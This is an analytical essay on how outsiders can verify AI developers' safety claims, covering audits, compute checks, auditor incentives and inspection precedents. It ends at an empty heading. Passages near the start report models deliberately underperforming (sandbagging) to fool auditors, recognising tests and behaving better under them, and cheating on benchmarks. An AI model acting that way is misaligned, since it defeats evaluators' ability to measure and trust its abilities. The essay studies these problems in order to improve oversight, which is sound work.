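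A low score may also mean that the testers failed to get the model's best performance. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of this problem by the UK AI Security Institute and two partners. One team prepared five models, two of which deliberately underperformed on some tests. After 160 hours, the auditors had classified only one of the five correctly. They missed one underperforming model and wrongly flagged all three honest ones. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models further, they classified two correctly, slightly below the 2.5 expected on average from random guessing.

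The game involved only five models, and their makers were trying to fool the auditors, so it doesn't show how often this happens in practice. Further training did bring out the full abilities of both underperforming models. It sometimes improved honest models too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been holding back. But an auditor checking a claim about what a model can do may not need to know why its first score was low. If the model can do something dangerous after a little extra training, a declaration that it lacks the ability is false or at least badly incomplete. This check requires permission to train the model, which ordinary black-box access doesn't include.

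A model may also behave differently because it recognises a test. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) introduces a tool for measuring how well models recognise evaluations and how recognisable each evaluation is, and reports that today's most advanced models can often tell when they are being tested. Recognition alone does not distort a result, since the model may have behaved the same way anyway. Evidence that recognition changes behaviour comes from experiments that alter it. *The Evaluation Differential* cites work by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which suppressing a model's reasoning about its situation made covert misbehaviour more common, and adding reasoning about being in a test made it less common.

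Anthropic ran a similar experiment on Claude Opus 4.6. In the system card, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*, it reports that suppressing the model's internal signs of recognising a test modestly increased some kinds of misbehaviour, especially cooperation with harmful instructions, but changed other results little. The model might therefore behave somewhat worse in real use than the tests suggested. Anthropic also offered a more reassuring explanation, that suspecting a test is part of how the model spots attempts at misuse. If so, the same suspicion would protect it in real use. Mowshowitz thinks it should not be hard to find out which explanation is right.

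Measuring whether a model recognises a test is difficult too. The simplest method is to count how often the model mentions that it might be in one. Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports a significantly higher rate than for earlier models. But a model can show signs of recognition without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's findings, reports that the company found internal signs in about 29% of the transcripts from its main behavioural tests of Claude Mythos Preview. For Opus 4.8, two measures gave conflicting results on whether recognition had risen. The commentary *Claude Opus 4.8 The System Card* reports that Anthropic seemed confident that one of them was wrong.

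A single recognition rate can also hide important differences. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) finds that a model's behavior depends on what kind of test it takes a prompt to be. A model that thinks a prompt is testing its abilities is more likely to comply, which could make it look less safe than it is in ordinary use. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 openly available models, warns that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which kind of recognition the researchers measured.

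More realistic tests would help. Anthropic gave its automated auditor the real instructions, tools and code that a deployed model would have, then had another AI model judge which transcripts were staged and which were real. On tests of whether a coding model cheats, the judge mistook the staged transcript for the real one 32.8% of the time, up from 4.6%. Random guessing between two transcripts would give 50%. The improvement was smaller when the task was implausible or the stakes were very high. That is a problem for declarations about catastrophic risk, because a test of whether a model would help start an epidemic is hard to disguise as ordinary work.

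Models can also pass tests in unintended ways. Anthropic lowered one of Opus 4.6's scores on BrowseComp, a web-research test, from 83.97% to 83.73% after finding three more answers reached this way. That correction was trivial, but the cheating METR found in GPT-5.6 Sol made METR's main measurement of that model useless. A developer that publishes a test result should therefore say how often the model cheated or recognised the test, and how the result changed when testers suppressed that recognition. If suppressing it raised the rate of harmful replies from 1% to 4%, the higher figure would be safer to rely on.

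### Proving that a stated test ran on a stated model

All this assumes that the developer ran the test it describes on the model it describes. Outsiders can confirm that much without seeing either the model or the test. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed and built a system for this using secure hardware. It relies on a trusted execution environment, a sealed area of a computer that encrypts its memory so that even the computer's owner can't read or alter what happens inside. It also relies on hashes, short digital fingerprints that change if anyone alters even one character of a file. The process works like this:

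1. The auditor and the regulator agree on the test's code and questions.
2. The sealed area starts up from published software, and the chip signs a statement of exactly what software it loaded. The signing key never leaves the chip.
3. The developer and the auditor each check that signature. The developer then sends in the model and the auditor sends in the test, both encrypted so that only the sealed area can read them.
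4. The sealed area computes hashes of the model, the code and the questions, runs the test, and releases a single overall result.
5. The chip signs a record that ties the hashes to the result, and the record goes into a public log.
6. When a customer later uses the model, another sealed area checks that the model's hash matches the log and refuses to run if it doesn't. The customer gets a signed receipt with each answer.

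The developer can't train the model to answer the questions because it never sees them. The weights stay hidden from the auditor. The last step would expose a developer that tested one model and sold another. The receipt also ties each answer to the customer's actual prompt, which would prevent the substitution that Goyal and colleagues' probes struggled to detect. If the model gives a dangerous answer, the customer can show the receipt to a regulator as evidence that the audit missed something.

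The prototype ran a small model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, on ordinary processors instead of AI chips. Each 100,000 tokens (short pieces of text) cost $5.80, about 48 times the $0.12 cost on an AI chip without the protection, and the prototype was about 110 times slower. Schnabl and colleagues expect AI chips with built-in security features to reduce the extra cost to as little as five times, but they had not built that version. The largest models need many chips working together, which the technology did not yet support when they wrote.

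Because memory was limited, the prototype also tested a compressed copy of the model, which answered 51.4% of general-knowledge questions correctly, compared with 58.9% for the original. The hardware can certify that the copy came from the original, but not that the two behave alike. If a developer tests a compressed copy and sells the original, customers still have to trust that the test results apply to the model they are buying.

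Everyone must also trust the company that made the secure hardware. Researchers have repeatedly found ways to attack such systems. The parties could run the same test on devices from several manufacturers, so that a false result would require every device to fail. But then a flaw in any one device could leak the model or the test.

Cryptographic proofs avoid the need to trust a manufacturer. The developer first publishes a commitment, which fixes the model without revealing it, then runs the model and produces a proof that the output came from the committed model and the stated input. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the weights, and forging one is practically impossible if the mathematics is sound. However, Schnabl and colleagues describe these proofs as orders of magnitude slower, so they may suit a small classifier that decides on loans long before they suit a large chatbot.

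Neither method shows whether the test was good. If everyone already believes the record of a biology exam, signing it doesn't make the exam better evidence about weapons. A model that can recognise tests can still do so inside a sealed area. Keeping the questions secret stops the developer from training on them, but it also stops other experts from judging their quality, so the regulator or a second auditor would have to do that for the public.

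The proof also covers only the models that the developer submits, so it would not cover an unsubmitted, more capable version that staff use internally. A developer could also submit twenty slightly different models and advertise only the one that passed. If the log recorded every attempt, outsiders would at least see the nineteen failures. But no log can list a model that the developer never submitted. To find one, a verifier has to examine the developer's computing.

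### Declared and undeclared computing

Training a leading AI model takes thousands of specialised chips for months, which makes it harder to hide than most of what a developer does. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, separates checks of declared computing from searches for undeclared computing. The paper is about states that suspect each other of cheating, but the distinction also applies to a regulator and a company.

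To check declared uses, a verifier tests whether a model and its outputs were produced as the developer described and have the properties the developer claims. One method is to repeat part of the training. The developer hands over its code, its data and saved copies of the model from different stages, and the verifier reruns a few stretches on trusted chips to see whether training from each copy produces the next. METR had to trust OpenAI's claim that nothing in training had directly pushed a model to hide misaligned reasoning. This method could support that claim, because the verifier could look for such pressure in the code and data, then confirm that they produced the model. But nobody yet has a reliable way to detect code and data designed to pass the check, a problem Baker and colleagues list as unsolved.

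A verifier starts searching for undeclared uses in the data centres it knows about. Suppose a developer has 10,000 chips for 90 days, or 900,000 chip-days, and declares 850,000. If power readings suggest that the chips were busy for 880,000 chip-days, the other 30,000 need explaining, which is equal to about 330 chips running for the whole period. But if the readings could be wrong by 10%, or 88,000 chip-days, the error could hide a secret project using almost a thousand chips. The method is therefore much better at finding a second large model than a small one. The developer could also use its declared chips for something other than what it said, so the verifier still has to check the declared uses.

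Verifiers can look for undeclared data centres using satellite images, suppliers' records and financial audits, but failing to find one doesn't prove that none exists. Researchers also disagree about how small a site can be and still matter. Baker and colleagues consider only projects that use thousands of chips. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, assume as a precaution that developers will be able to spread training over many smaller sites with little loss of efficiency. If they are right, verifiers would have to monitor far more sites.

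Harack and colleagues judge that states cannot yet verify rules about what data centres compute, but could after about five years of serious effort. That would mean installing special monitoring hardware in data centres and building a shared data centre that all sides trust to analyse the data confidentially. Baker and colleagues are also hopeful about the long term. They describe three technical methods: security features built into chips, devices that record the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. They warn that cheats could probably get around all three until researchers make substantial progress.

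Their other three methods depend on people. Whistleblower programmes and staff interviews need no new technology, and governments already have intelligence agencies. How well these methods work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. A secret training run on thousands of chips would probably involve engineers, data-centre staff and accountants, any of whom might talk.

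A regulator checking one company has some advantages over a state checking a rival. Many developers rent computing from other companies, which keep their own invoices and usage records. A regulator with the power to demand those records could compare them with the declared training runs without waiting for new chips. The comparison wouldn't show what an unexplained run was for, but the auditor could then ask the developer about that run.

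## Who pays the auditor and who controls publication

An auditor with full access to a developer's records can find that a safety declaration is false and still not report it. In most proposed markets for AI audits, the developer chooses the auditor, pays it and decides whether to hire it again. The contract may also let the developer remove parts of the report.

### When staying quiet pays

Suppose an auditor expects future work worth v from a client, and a damning report would lose it that work with probability q. If the auditor stays quiet, someone discovers the omission with probability d, and the auditor then loses L through fines, lawsuits and damage to its reputation. The auditor profits from staying quiet when qv > dL, much as a declarant profits from lying when the gain exceeds the expected penalty.

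For example, if the future work is worth $2.5 million and a damning report has a 40% chance of losing it, honesty costs the auditor $1 million on average. If silence has a 5% chance of being discovered and discovery would cost the auditor $10 million, silence costs $500,000 on average. Repeat checks that raised the chance of discovery to 20% would reverse the result. A rule that stopped the client from choosing its auditor would also reverse it, because q, the chance that a damning report loses the work, would then be zero.

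The prospect of future work can influence evaluators even when the work is unpaid. Evaluators have told Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the California legislator, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in," Jefferson Public Radio reports. METR and Redwood Research, the nonprofits that investigated the Hugging Face break-in, acknowledged a similar pressure, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026). They stood by their findings but said that the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents had shaped their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting the report.

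### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best experiment on auditors' incentives comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where many industrial plants must hire a private auditor to measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) studied 473 plants over two years, randomly moving about half to a new system and leaving the rest to hire auditors as usual.

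The new system changed several things together:

- Plants no longer chose their auditors, who received their assignments at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee, so the plant had no payment to withhold.
- Technicians returned to a random sample of plants and repeated the auditors' readings.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

The researchers also had technicians repeat auditors' readings under the old system. The auditors had reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), but the technicians found that 59% did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as compliant. The plants also reduced their pollution, by 0.21 standard deviations on average across pollutants, and the worst polluters accounted for most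 of the reduction.

Because the researchers chose the plants at random, they can attribute both changes to the package, but they can't say how much each part contributed. Repeat checks might have worked even if plants had still chosen their auditors, or central payment might have done little without the checks. Comparing the two years doesn't isolate the effect of the accuracy bonus either, since auditors and plants also had more experience of the system by the second year. Some audit firms worked under both systems and reported more honestly under the new one, which suggests that the old system's false readings came more from incentives than from incompetence.

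The results apply best to AI claims that a second person can check by repeating the measurement. An evaluator can rerun a developer's hacking test and compare the scores, just as a technician can remeasure a chimney's emissions. Nobody can remeasure whether a risk is "acceptable", so repeat checks would do less to keep auditors honest about that judgement. The drop in pollution also depended on a regulator that plants expected to act on bad reports. Honest audits might change AI developers' behaviour much less if the only consequence were bad press.

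### The credit-rating comparison

Critics of AI audit markets usually cite credit-rating agencies, the firms that grade how likely a debt is to be repaid, as a warning. Scholl's *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* describes how banks before the 2008 financial crisis packaged loans and paid an agency to rate them. If an analyst refused to give a package the top grade, AAA, the bank could go to a competitor. Any penalty for an inaccurate rating would arrive years later and would not threaten the agency's survival, while refusing business would lose it customers immediately. In the terms used above, q was high and dL was low.

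There is good evidence that bond ratings depended on who paid for them. Moody's began charging bond issuers a few years before Standard & Poor's, which charged investors until 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. Standard & Poor's gave lower ratings than Moody's while it charged investors, but the difference disappeared after it began charging issuers. Its ratings rose mainly where the fees were large or the bonds were weak.

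In *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, Griffin and Tang (2012) examined 916 packages of debt from the years before the crash. One leading agency often gave its top grade to a larger share of a package than its own model supported, and the packages with the biggest adjustments later suffered the worst downgrades. Incentives were only part of the problem, because the agencies' models also underestimated how many borrowers could default at once. An agency that followed its model honestly would still have been too optimistic.

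AI audits could be worse in some ways. There are only a few leading developers, so losing one as a client would hurt an auditor badly. Scholl also points out that some buyers of AI products may prefer a lenient auditor, because they want better features and much of the harm would fall on other people, whereas buyers of bad debt lost their own money.

The comparison with credit rating agencies is weaker for today's AI evaluators. Before 2008, many investors could hold only highly rated debt, so a bank needed a good rating to sell its packaged debt. A developer can sell a model without any certificate, and several evaluators don't accept fees from the companies they assess. The comparison would be much closer if developers had to hire auditors whose approval protected them in court. Connecticut is moving in that direction. Its pilot scheme allows up to five private verifiers, whose certificates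 would help developers in court without fully shielding them from liability, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*. Developers would typically choose and pay their own verifiers under such schemes, including the federal FRONTIER Act.

### How evaluators pay for their work

METR does not take payment from developers for its evaluations, although it accepts free model access and computing credits. Its largest publicly announced grant, about $17 million, came in 2024 from donors through the Audacious Project, a philanthropic programme. The grant is large for a nonprofit but small compared with the cost of examining advanced models. If METR had to buy computing at the rate of the Hugging Face investigation, about $400,000 for six days, the whole grant would cover about 255 days of computing.

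Transluce, another nonprofit evaluator, also declined payment for its current work at OpenAI, but it still depends on the company for resources it needs to do the work. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that OpenAI will cover computing costs and provide devices and temporary workspace.

Goodfire, which studies models' internal workings, has a different kind of conflict of interest. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion before choosing it as an assessor, and that Goodfire declined. The refusal is somewhat reassuring, but an evaluator's shareholders might still hope for another offer. OpenAI says its own researchers are the main audience for Goodfire's findings, so the work may be closer to consulting than auditing.

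### What evaluators may publish

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control." Days later, OpenAI said that assessors should have "editorial independence." OpenAI also published principles for assessments, which include giving a company time to fix problems before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). A short delay makes sense if the report describes a security flaw that criminals could exploit, but a delay with no deadline could let the company block publication.

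Two people familiar with the private negotiations, however, told Reuters that both companies were still seeking strict editorial control on October 5. By October 8, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had apparently progressed. One proposal for protecting trade secrets was for the companies' employees to watch evaluators work.

Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said that it did not accurately describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, conclusions and publications. With new evaluators, it reserved the right to comment on reports and approve them. OpenAI said it was only redacting confidential information, as usual, and was not seeking approval over the full text of reports. It also said evaluators could disclose major redactions.

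Neither reply rules out what the anonymous sources said. Anthropic denied only that the description fitted all its discussions, and a company can control a report without approving every sentence. Approval rights over new evaluators are particularly worrying, because newcomers have the most to gain from being invited back. Anthropic's reason, that new evaluators are still learning how its models work, would justify letting the company correct factual errors, but it doesn't explain why the company should have the final decision.

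Redactions can also weaken a finding by removing the evidence for it. If a report said that a developer's monitoring was inadequate, but the company removed the test results that showed why, readers would have only the evaluator's word against the developer's. In METR's earlier pilot with four developers, METR wrote the public report, but the companies approved which non-public information it could disclose.

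### The dismissals at OpenAI

An evaluator also needs employees who are willing to talk. At the start of October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI told him verbally it was firing him over how he communicated with METR, but didn't say what he had done wrong. He added that talking to METR was his job, but he believed the real reason for his firing was his repeated warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor its AI agents' reasoning.

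According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), Balesni said OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied.

OpenAI said an investigation had found that all three researchers violated clear policies on sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out," according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* reports that the company also said the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside evaluator. OpenAI has not publicly described the violations in any detail.

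Outsiders can't tell who is right. A company may fire someone for a real breach of confidentiality that it may have legal reasons not to describe, or it could use a vague policy as a pretext. Either way, employees who see a colleague lose his job after working with METR, and don't know which rule he broke, have good reason to say less to the next evaluator. OpenAI could reduce that fear without discussing the three cases by publishing a clear list of what employees may tell assessors.

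### What the companies had agreed by December

OpenAI announced its November agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire just after California sued it over the Hugging Face attack and dozens of other alleged losses of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. An evaluator's report could become evidence in such a lawsuit, so a developer has another reason to care how the report is worded.

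The table compares the two OpenAI agreements with the most detailed public terms and Anthropic's October arrangement with METR.

| Arrangement | Access | What the company can keep out of the report | What the evaluator can say about the gaps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| METR at Anthropic | Roughly that of an employee | Customer data, privileged material, model architecture and similar information | What kind of material is missing and whether removing it was justified |
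| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months, to test whether models could secretly work against their developers | Confidential information, including evidence for conclusions | How redactions affect the conclusions |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks with selected models and OpenAI's own alignment tests | Non-public information and all results about internal-only models | Which requests OpenAI refused and how that affected the conclusions |

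Transluce calls the rule on internal-only models an important restriction. The main model in the Hugging Face attack was internal, so a similar finding could not appear in Transluce's public report. It would go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive the full report. The committee could act on the finding, but the public would not know that action was needed.

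Apollo also can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Some check is reasonable, because an employee can be mistaken or repeat gossip. But OpenAI shouldn't be the only source of confirmation for a complaint about OpenAI. Apollo is at least allowed to say when OpenAI refuses to confirm something. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says this right to explain Apollo's working conditions and their limits is essential to the pilot.

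Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, objected that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that assessors can ask to speak to more people, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) complains that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of the outside team. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but Transluce confirms that OpenAI must approve its embedded staff. This lets OpenAI screen them for conflicts of interest and security problems, which is sensible, but a company could also use that power to exclude its toughest critics.

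Mowshowitz notes that none of the four assessments covers whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. That is the central question in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, and the assessors' reports would not answer it even if every assessor could publish freely.

In early December, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said that OpenAI was limiting the entire assessment to part of one model's training. OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access, which covered the company's largest training run so far, and that Apollo could ask for more. According to Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026), Nightingale predicted that Apollo would probably have to report that it couldn't reach a conclusion. Neither side publicly identified a request that OpenAI had refused. Transluce's plan to publish its requests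 and OpenAI's answers would make such disputes much easier to judge.

### Changing who chooses and pays

Having a regulator assign auditors, as in Gujarat, would stop developers from choosing lenient ones. Scholl objects that random assignment would also remove the competition that is supposed to make private auditors improve their tests. But if developers choose their own auditors, auditors compete partly by being cheap and undemanding. A regulator could instead assign more work to auditors whose findings hold up under repeat checks.

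The shortage of auditors is a bigger problem. A random draw could send biologists to assess a hacking risk, so the regulator would have to draw from a separate list for each subject, and some lists might have only two names. Developers' demands for exclusivity would make this worse. With four qualified groups and five developers, one developer would always be without an auditor if no group could work inside two companies at once.

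Under pooled funding, an independent fund would choose the assessors instead of the state. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) suggests that each leading company contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. It estimates that this would come to between $10 million and $50 million per company, about what large listed companies pay for financial audits. One contribution at the upper end would be almost three times METR's $17 million grant. The fund would also pay the assessors, and a nonprofit would run it with advice from industry and civil society. Jefferson Public Radio reports that Anthropic has endorsed the general idea of pooled payment.

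Paying assessors from a fund would make their next fee depend less on a favorable report, as long as companies couldn't influence the fund's choices or stop contributing after a report they disliked. A compulsory levy would therefore be safer than voluntary contributions. However, the fund might not be able to guarantee assessors access to the developers they assess. If developers still controlled access, assessors would still have a reason to please them so that they would be let back in.

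Accreditation helps mainly with competence. Koivula and Tlaie would require assessors to have a record of relevant work and strong security, and would rotate those who work with a single company. But Gujarat's auditors needed official certification and the US government recognised the credit-rating agencies, and both groups still produced misleading reports. An auditor fears losing its licence only if someone is likely to catch its mistakes and the government is willing to act. Scholl argues that governments have avoided destroying large accounting firms because so few remain, and AI auditors may be even harder to replace.

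Compulsory liability insurance would give insurers a financial reason to estimate a developer's risk accurately. The Institute for Law & AI prefers it to verifiers that developers choose and pay, because an insurer that underestimated the risk could lose its own capital. Suppose a developer buys $1 billion of cover, and the insurer puts the annual chance of a full claim at 0.1%. The insurer would charge at least $1 million a year. If the true chance is 1%, it should expect to pay $10 million a year in claims, so it has a strong incentive to test the model carefully and charge more for a dangerous one. The developer could still shop around for a lenient insurer, but that insurer would be risking its own money, unlike a lenient rating agency.

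That incentive may be weak for rare disasters. Even with a 1% annual chance of a claim, an insurer has about a 90% chance of going ten years without one, so a manager who charged too little could look successful for a decade. The policy limit also caps the insurer's loss. With a $1 billion limit, the insurer would pay the same for a $1 trillion catastrophe as for a $1 billion one, and would have little reason to distinguish between them. Koivula and Tlaie add that AI risks may be global and affect many parts of the economy at once, which makes them harder to insure than car accidents. They also think insurance would need strong liability laws, since an insurer has nothing to pay if courts don't hold the developer responsible.

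Insurance wouldn't settle the dispute over publication either. An insurer that found a dangerous flaw could raise the premium or refuse cover without telling anyone why, and it might prefer to keep its findings from competing insurers.

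## Ways to limit scrutiny without making declarations uncheckable

Even an auditor that the developer neither chose nor pays can check only what the law or the contract lets it see. The table compares five designs that limit scrutiny but still give someone a chance to discover a false declaration.

| Design | What it protects | What it makes harder | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
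| Full access, limited publication | Trade secrets and private data | Using secrecy as an excuse to keep evidence from the auditor | Redacting the bad news, writing vague standards |
| Deeper checks when there is reason to doubt | The time and privacy of most honest declarants | Relying on well-coached wording that other evidence contradicts | Lies that raise no suspicion |
| Full checks of a random few | Everyone the draw misses | Learning how to avoid suspicion | Leaving items off the list, writing vague standards |
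| A duty to investigate before declaring | The verifier's time, and the company's control of its own tests | Avoiding knowledge of a problem | Running weak tests |
| Limits that expire or depend on risk | Low-risk declarants, and secrets while they matter | Relying on an old result for a changed product | Staying just below a threshold |

### How the five designs work

Companies negotiating a merger already give outsiders wide access while limiting what those outsiders can pass on. Brundage and colleagues describe "clean teams" that study confidential information in an isolated room or computer system and stay out of decisions where that knowledge could create a conflict of interest. An auditor could read a developer's unpublished training methods on similar terms. The developer could still redact the auditor's report, as developers can in Illinois, so a regulator needs the full text.

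The choice between following up suspicions and checking at random depends partly on how much testing each requires. In the earlier invented example of 100 declarations, a truth test of all 100 exposed half of the 20 false ones. Suppose that warning signs, such as contradictions between a company's public and internal documents, appear in 12 of the false declarations and eight of the true ones. Testing only those 20 would expose six false declarations with a fifth of the tests, while testing 20 at random would expose two on average.

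On these numbers, checking declarations that show warning signs looks much better than checking at random. But declarants can learn what raises suspicion, as the vaccine activist's followers did, whereas they can't predict a random check. Random checks also show how many false declarations the warning signs miss, which was unknown in the case of the flagged Paycheck Protection loans. A verifier with money for 20 checks might therefore use 15 on suspicious declarations and five on random ones.

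There are so few leading AI developers that a regulator would have to pick claims at random rather than companies. Suppose a developer makes 20 checkable claims in a year, five of them false, and an auditor fully tests four. The chance that all four are true is about 28%. If only one of the 20 is false, that chance rises to 80%, so random checks are much better at catching habitual lying than a single important lie. The claims with the highest stakes therefore need checking every time.

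A duty to investigate would require a developer to run suitable tests before declaring that its model can't help someone make a biological weapon, and to keep the logs. Executives could no longer protect themselves by not finding out what the model can do. The Federal Trade Commission's rule on evidence for advertising claims works similarly. A developer could still choose tests that its model was sure to pass, so the duty works best with a public list of minimum tests, or at least a record of which tests the developer considered and why it rejected any of them.

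A clean audit result should also expire, because a developer can make a model more dangerous without retraining it, for example by connecting it to a new tool or loosening a filter. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors list the assumptions behind each finding, and that the finding lapse automatically when an important one stops being true. They also suggest reviewing slow-changing things such as safety culture once or twice a year, new models and serious incidents as they arise, and a model's everyday behaviour continuously. Redactions could expire too. For example, a developer might have to publish the omitted details of a security flaw 90 days after fixing it.

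### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits. A developer might declare, "No model we have trained can carry out a serious cyberattack on its own, including the models that only our staff use." The table shows what an auditor who found nothing wrong could say about that claim at each level.

| Level | What the auditor sees | What it takes on trust | What it could say |
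| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AAL-1, limited assurance (weeks to a few months) | Versions of one system, with safety filters on and off; some internal documents; key staff | The company's account of its training and practices | "In three weeks of testing, we saw no sign that the public model can do this." |
| AAL-2, moderate (months) | Part of the inner workings of key systems; samples of logs; computing records; staff from several departments | That the samples are representative and the company isn't actively deceiving it | "We reran some of the company's hacking tests on its main models, including an internal one, and got the same results." |
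| AAL-3, high (years) | All models in full, their training data, and any system or decision it wants to examine | That the monitoring works, and at least one auditor is honest and competent | "We found no such model, and no undisclosed training run above the agreed size." |
| AAL-4, very high (continuous) | All of that, plus tamper-evident records, surprise inspections and hardware samples | That nobody has found a completely new way to cheat or an unknown flaw in well-studied cryptography | "We found no such model, and no known method would have let the company hide one." |

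Only the AAL-4 statement covers the whole declaration. The AAL-1 auditor can't say much about internal models because it has tested only one system. The AAL-2 auditor has tested an internal model, but would miss one that the company deliberately left out of its records.

An AAL-3 auditor would catch most concealment, including a large secret training run. But the audit relies on monitoring equipment, and a determined company might tamper with that equipment or with the chips. At AAL-4, several audit teams with no shared dependencies also attack the monitoring system to see whether it can be fooled, and take apart sample chips to check for tampering. Whistleblowers could earn rewards for reporting unrecorded computing. Brundage and colleagues therefore think only AAL-4 can rule out materially significant deception, though they accept that no system of checks gives an absolute guarantee.

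Even an AAL-4 audit couldn't prove the declaration true, because the best available hacking tests might not bring out a model's full abilities.

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-1 audits were already possible and AAL-2 audits would become possible by mid-2026, given investment in standard methods and in protecting trade secrets. They recommended AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as the near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They thought AAL-3 might become possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but called both dates uncertain and assumed large investments would begin soon. METR's arrangement at Anthropic, which includes access to staff and internal tools, looks closest to AAL-2.

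### What nuclear inspectors missed in Iraq

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear facilities to check that countries aren't diverting material to weapons. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspection teams uncovered a large secret weapons programme in Iraq. The programme had gone "virtually undetected" during annual inspections of Iraq's declared facilities, according to the Congressional Research Service's *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements*.

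Some of the secret work had taken place at sites that inspectors were already visiting. According to DFAT, Australia's foreign affairs department, the rules restricted routine inspections to agreed "strategic points", so inspectors could not enter other buildings there. The *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* says the IAEA could have applied its rules better, but attributes the failure mainly to the rules. The IAEA says its checks had worked well on declared material, but that it was not well equipped to find anything undeclared.

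The agency first tried deeper checks in cases of doubt. In 1992, its board confirmed its right to make special inspections, as an IAEA article recounts. Inspectors' samples contradicted what North Korea had said about its plutonium, and in February 1993 the agency asked to inspect two more sites. North Korea refused, despite the agency's legal right to inspect, and the next month it announced that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Other governments could at least infer from the refusal that something was probably wrong.

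According to a document on Iran Watch's website, the board approved the Model Additional Protocol in May 1997, giving the agency new legal powers. Countries that adopt it must give the agency much more information about their nuclear activities and much wider physical access. Inspectors already at a site can generally ask to enter any building there at two hours' notice, which addresses the problem they had in Iraq.

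Countries had long worried that inspections would be expensive and expose their companies' secrets. According to a US government analysis, *U.S.-IAEA Safeguards Agreement*, the United States offered to accept inspections itself to show that joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty would not put other countries at a commercial disadvantage. The analysis calls this offer critical to winning over countries such as Germany and Japan.

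Under the Additional Protocol's provisions for managed access, a country can ask to restrict what inspectors see in order to protect trade secrets, physical security, or information that would help others build weapons. A plant might cover a control panel or switch off a computer screen. But the restrictions must not prevent inspectors from getting credible assurance that the place contains no undeclared nuclear material or activity. Illinois lets AI developers restrict note-taking and copying without a similar condition. The state could add one, so that a developer that banned copying would have to give the auditor another way to compare its test logs with its framework.

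States choose whether to adopt the protocol, so those with the most to hide can stay out. By March 2023, it was in force for 141 states and Euratom, the European nuclear body. Another 13 states had signed it but not brought it into force.

The Iraqi case supports giving auditors access to models that a developer hasn't listed, since the main model in the Hugging Face attack was one that OpenAI never meant to release. But nuclear material is scarce, physical and measurable, and it leaves traces that inspectors can find with a cotton swab. Someone can copy a model to another building in hours without leaving physical traces. The hardest part of an AI audit is deciding whether the declared activities are safe enough, which nuclear inspectors don't have to do. AI should be easier in one respect, because a country can leave a treaty, but a company can't opt out of the law where it does business.

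### Boeing's authority to certify its own aircraft

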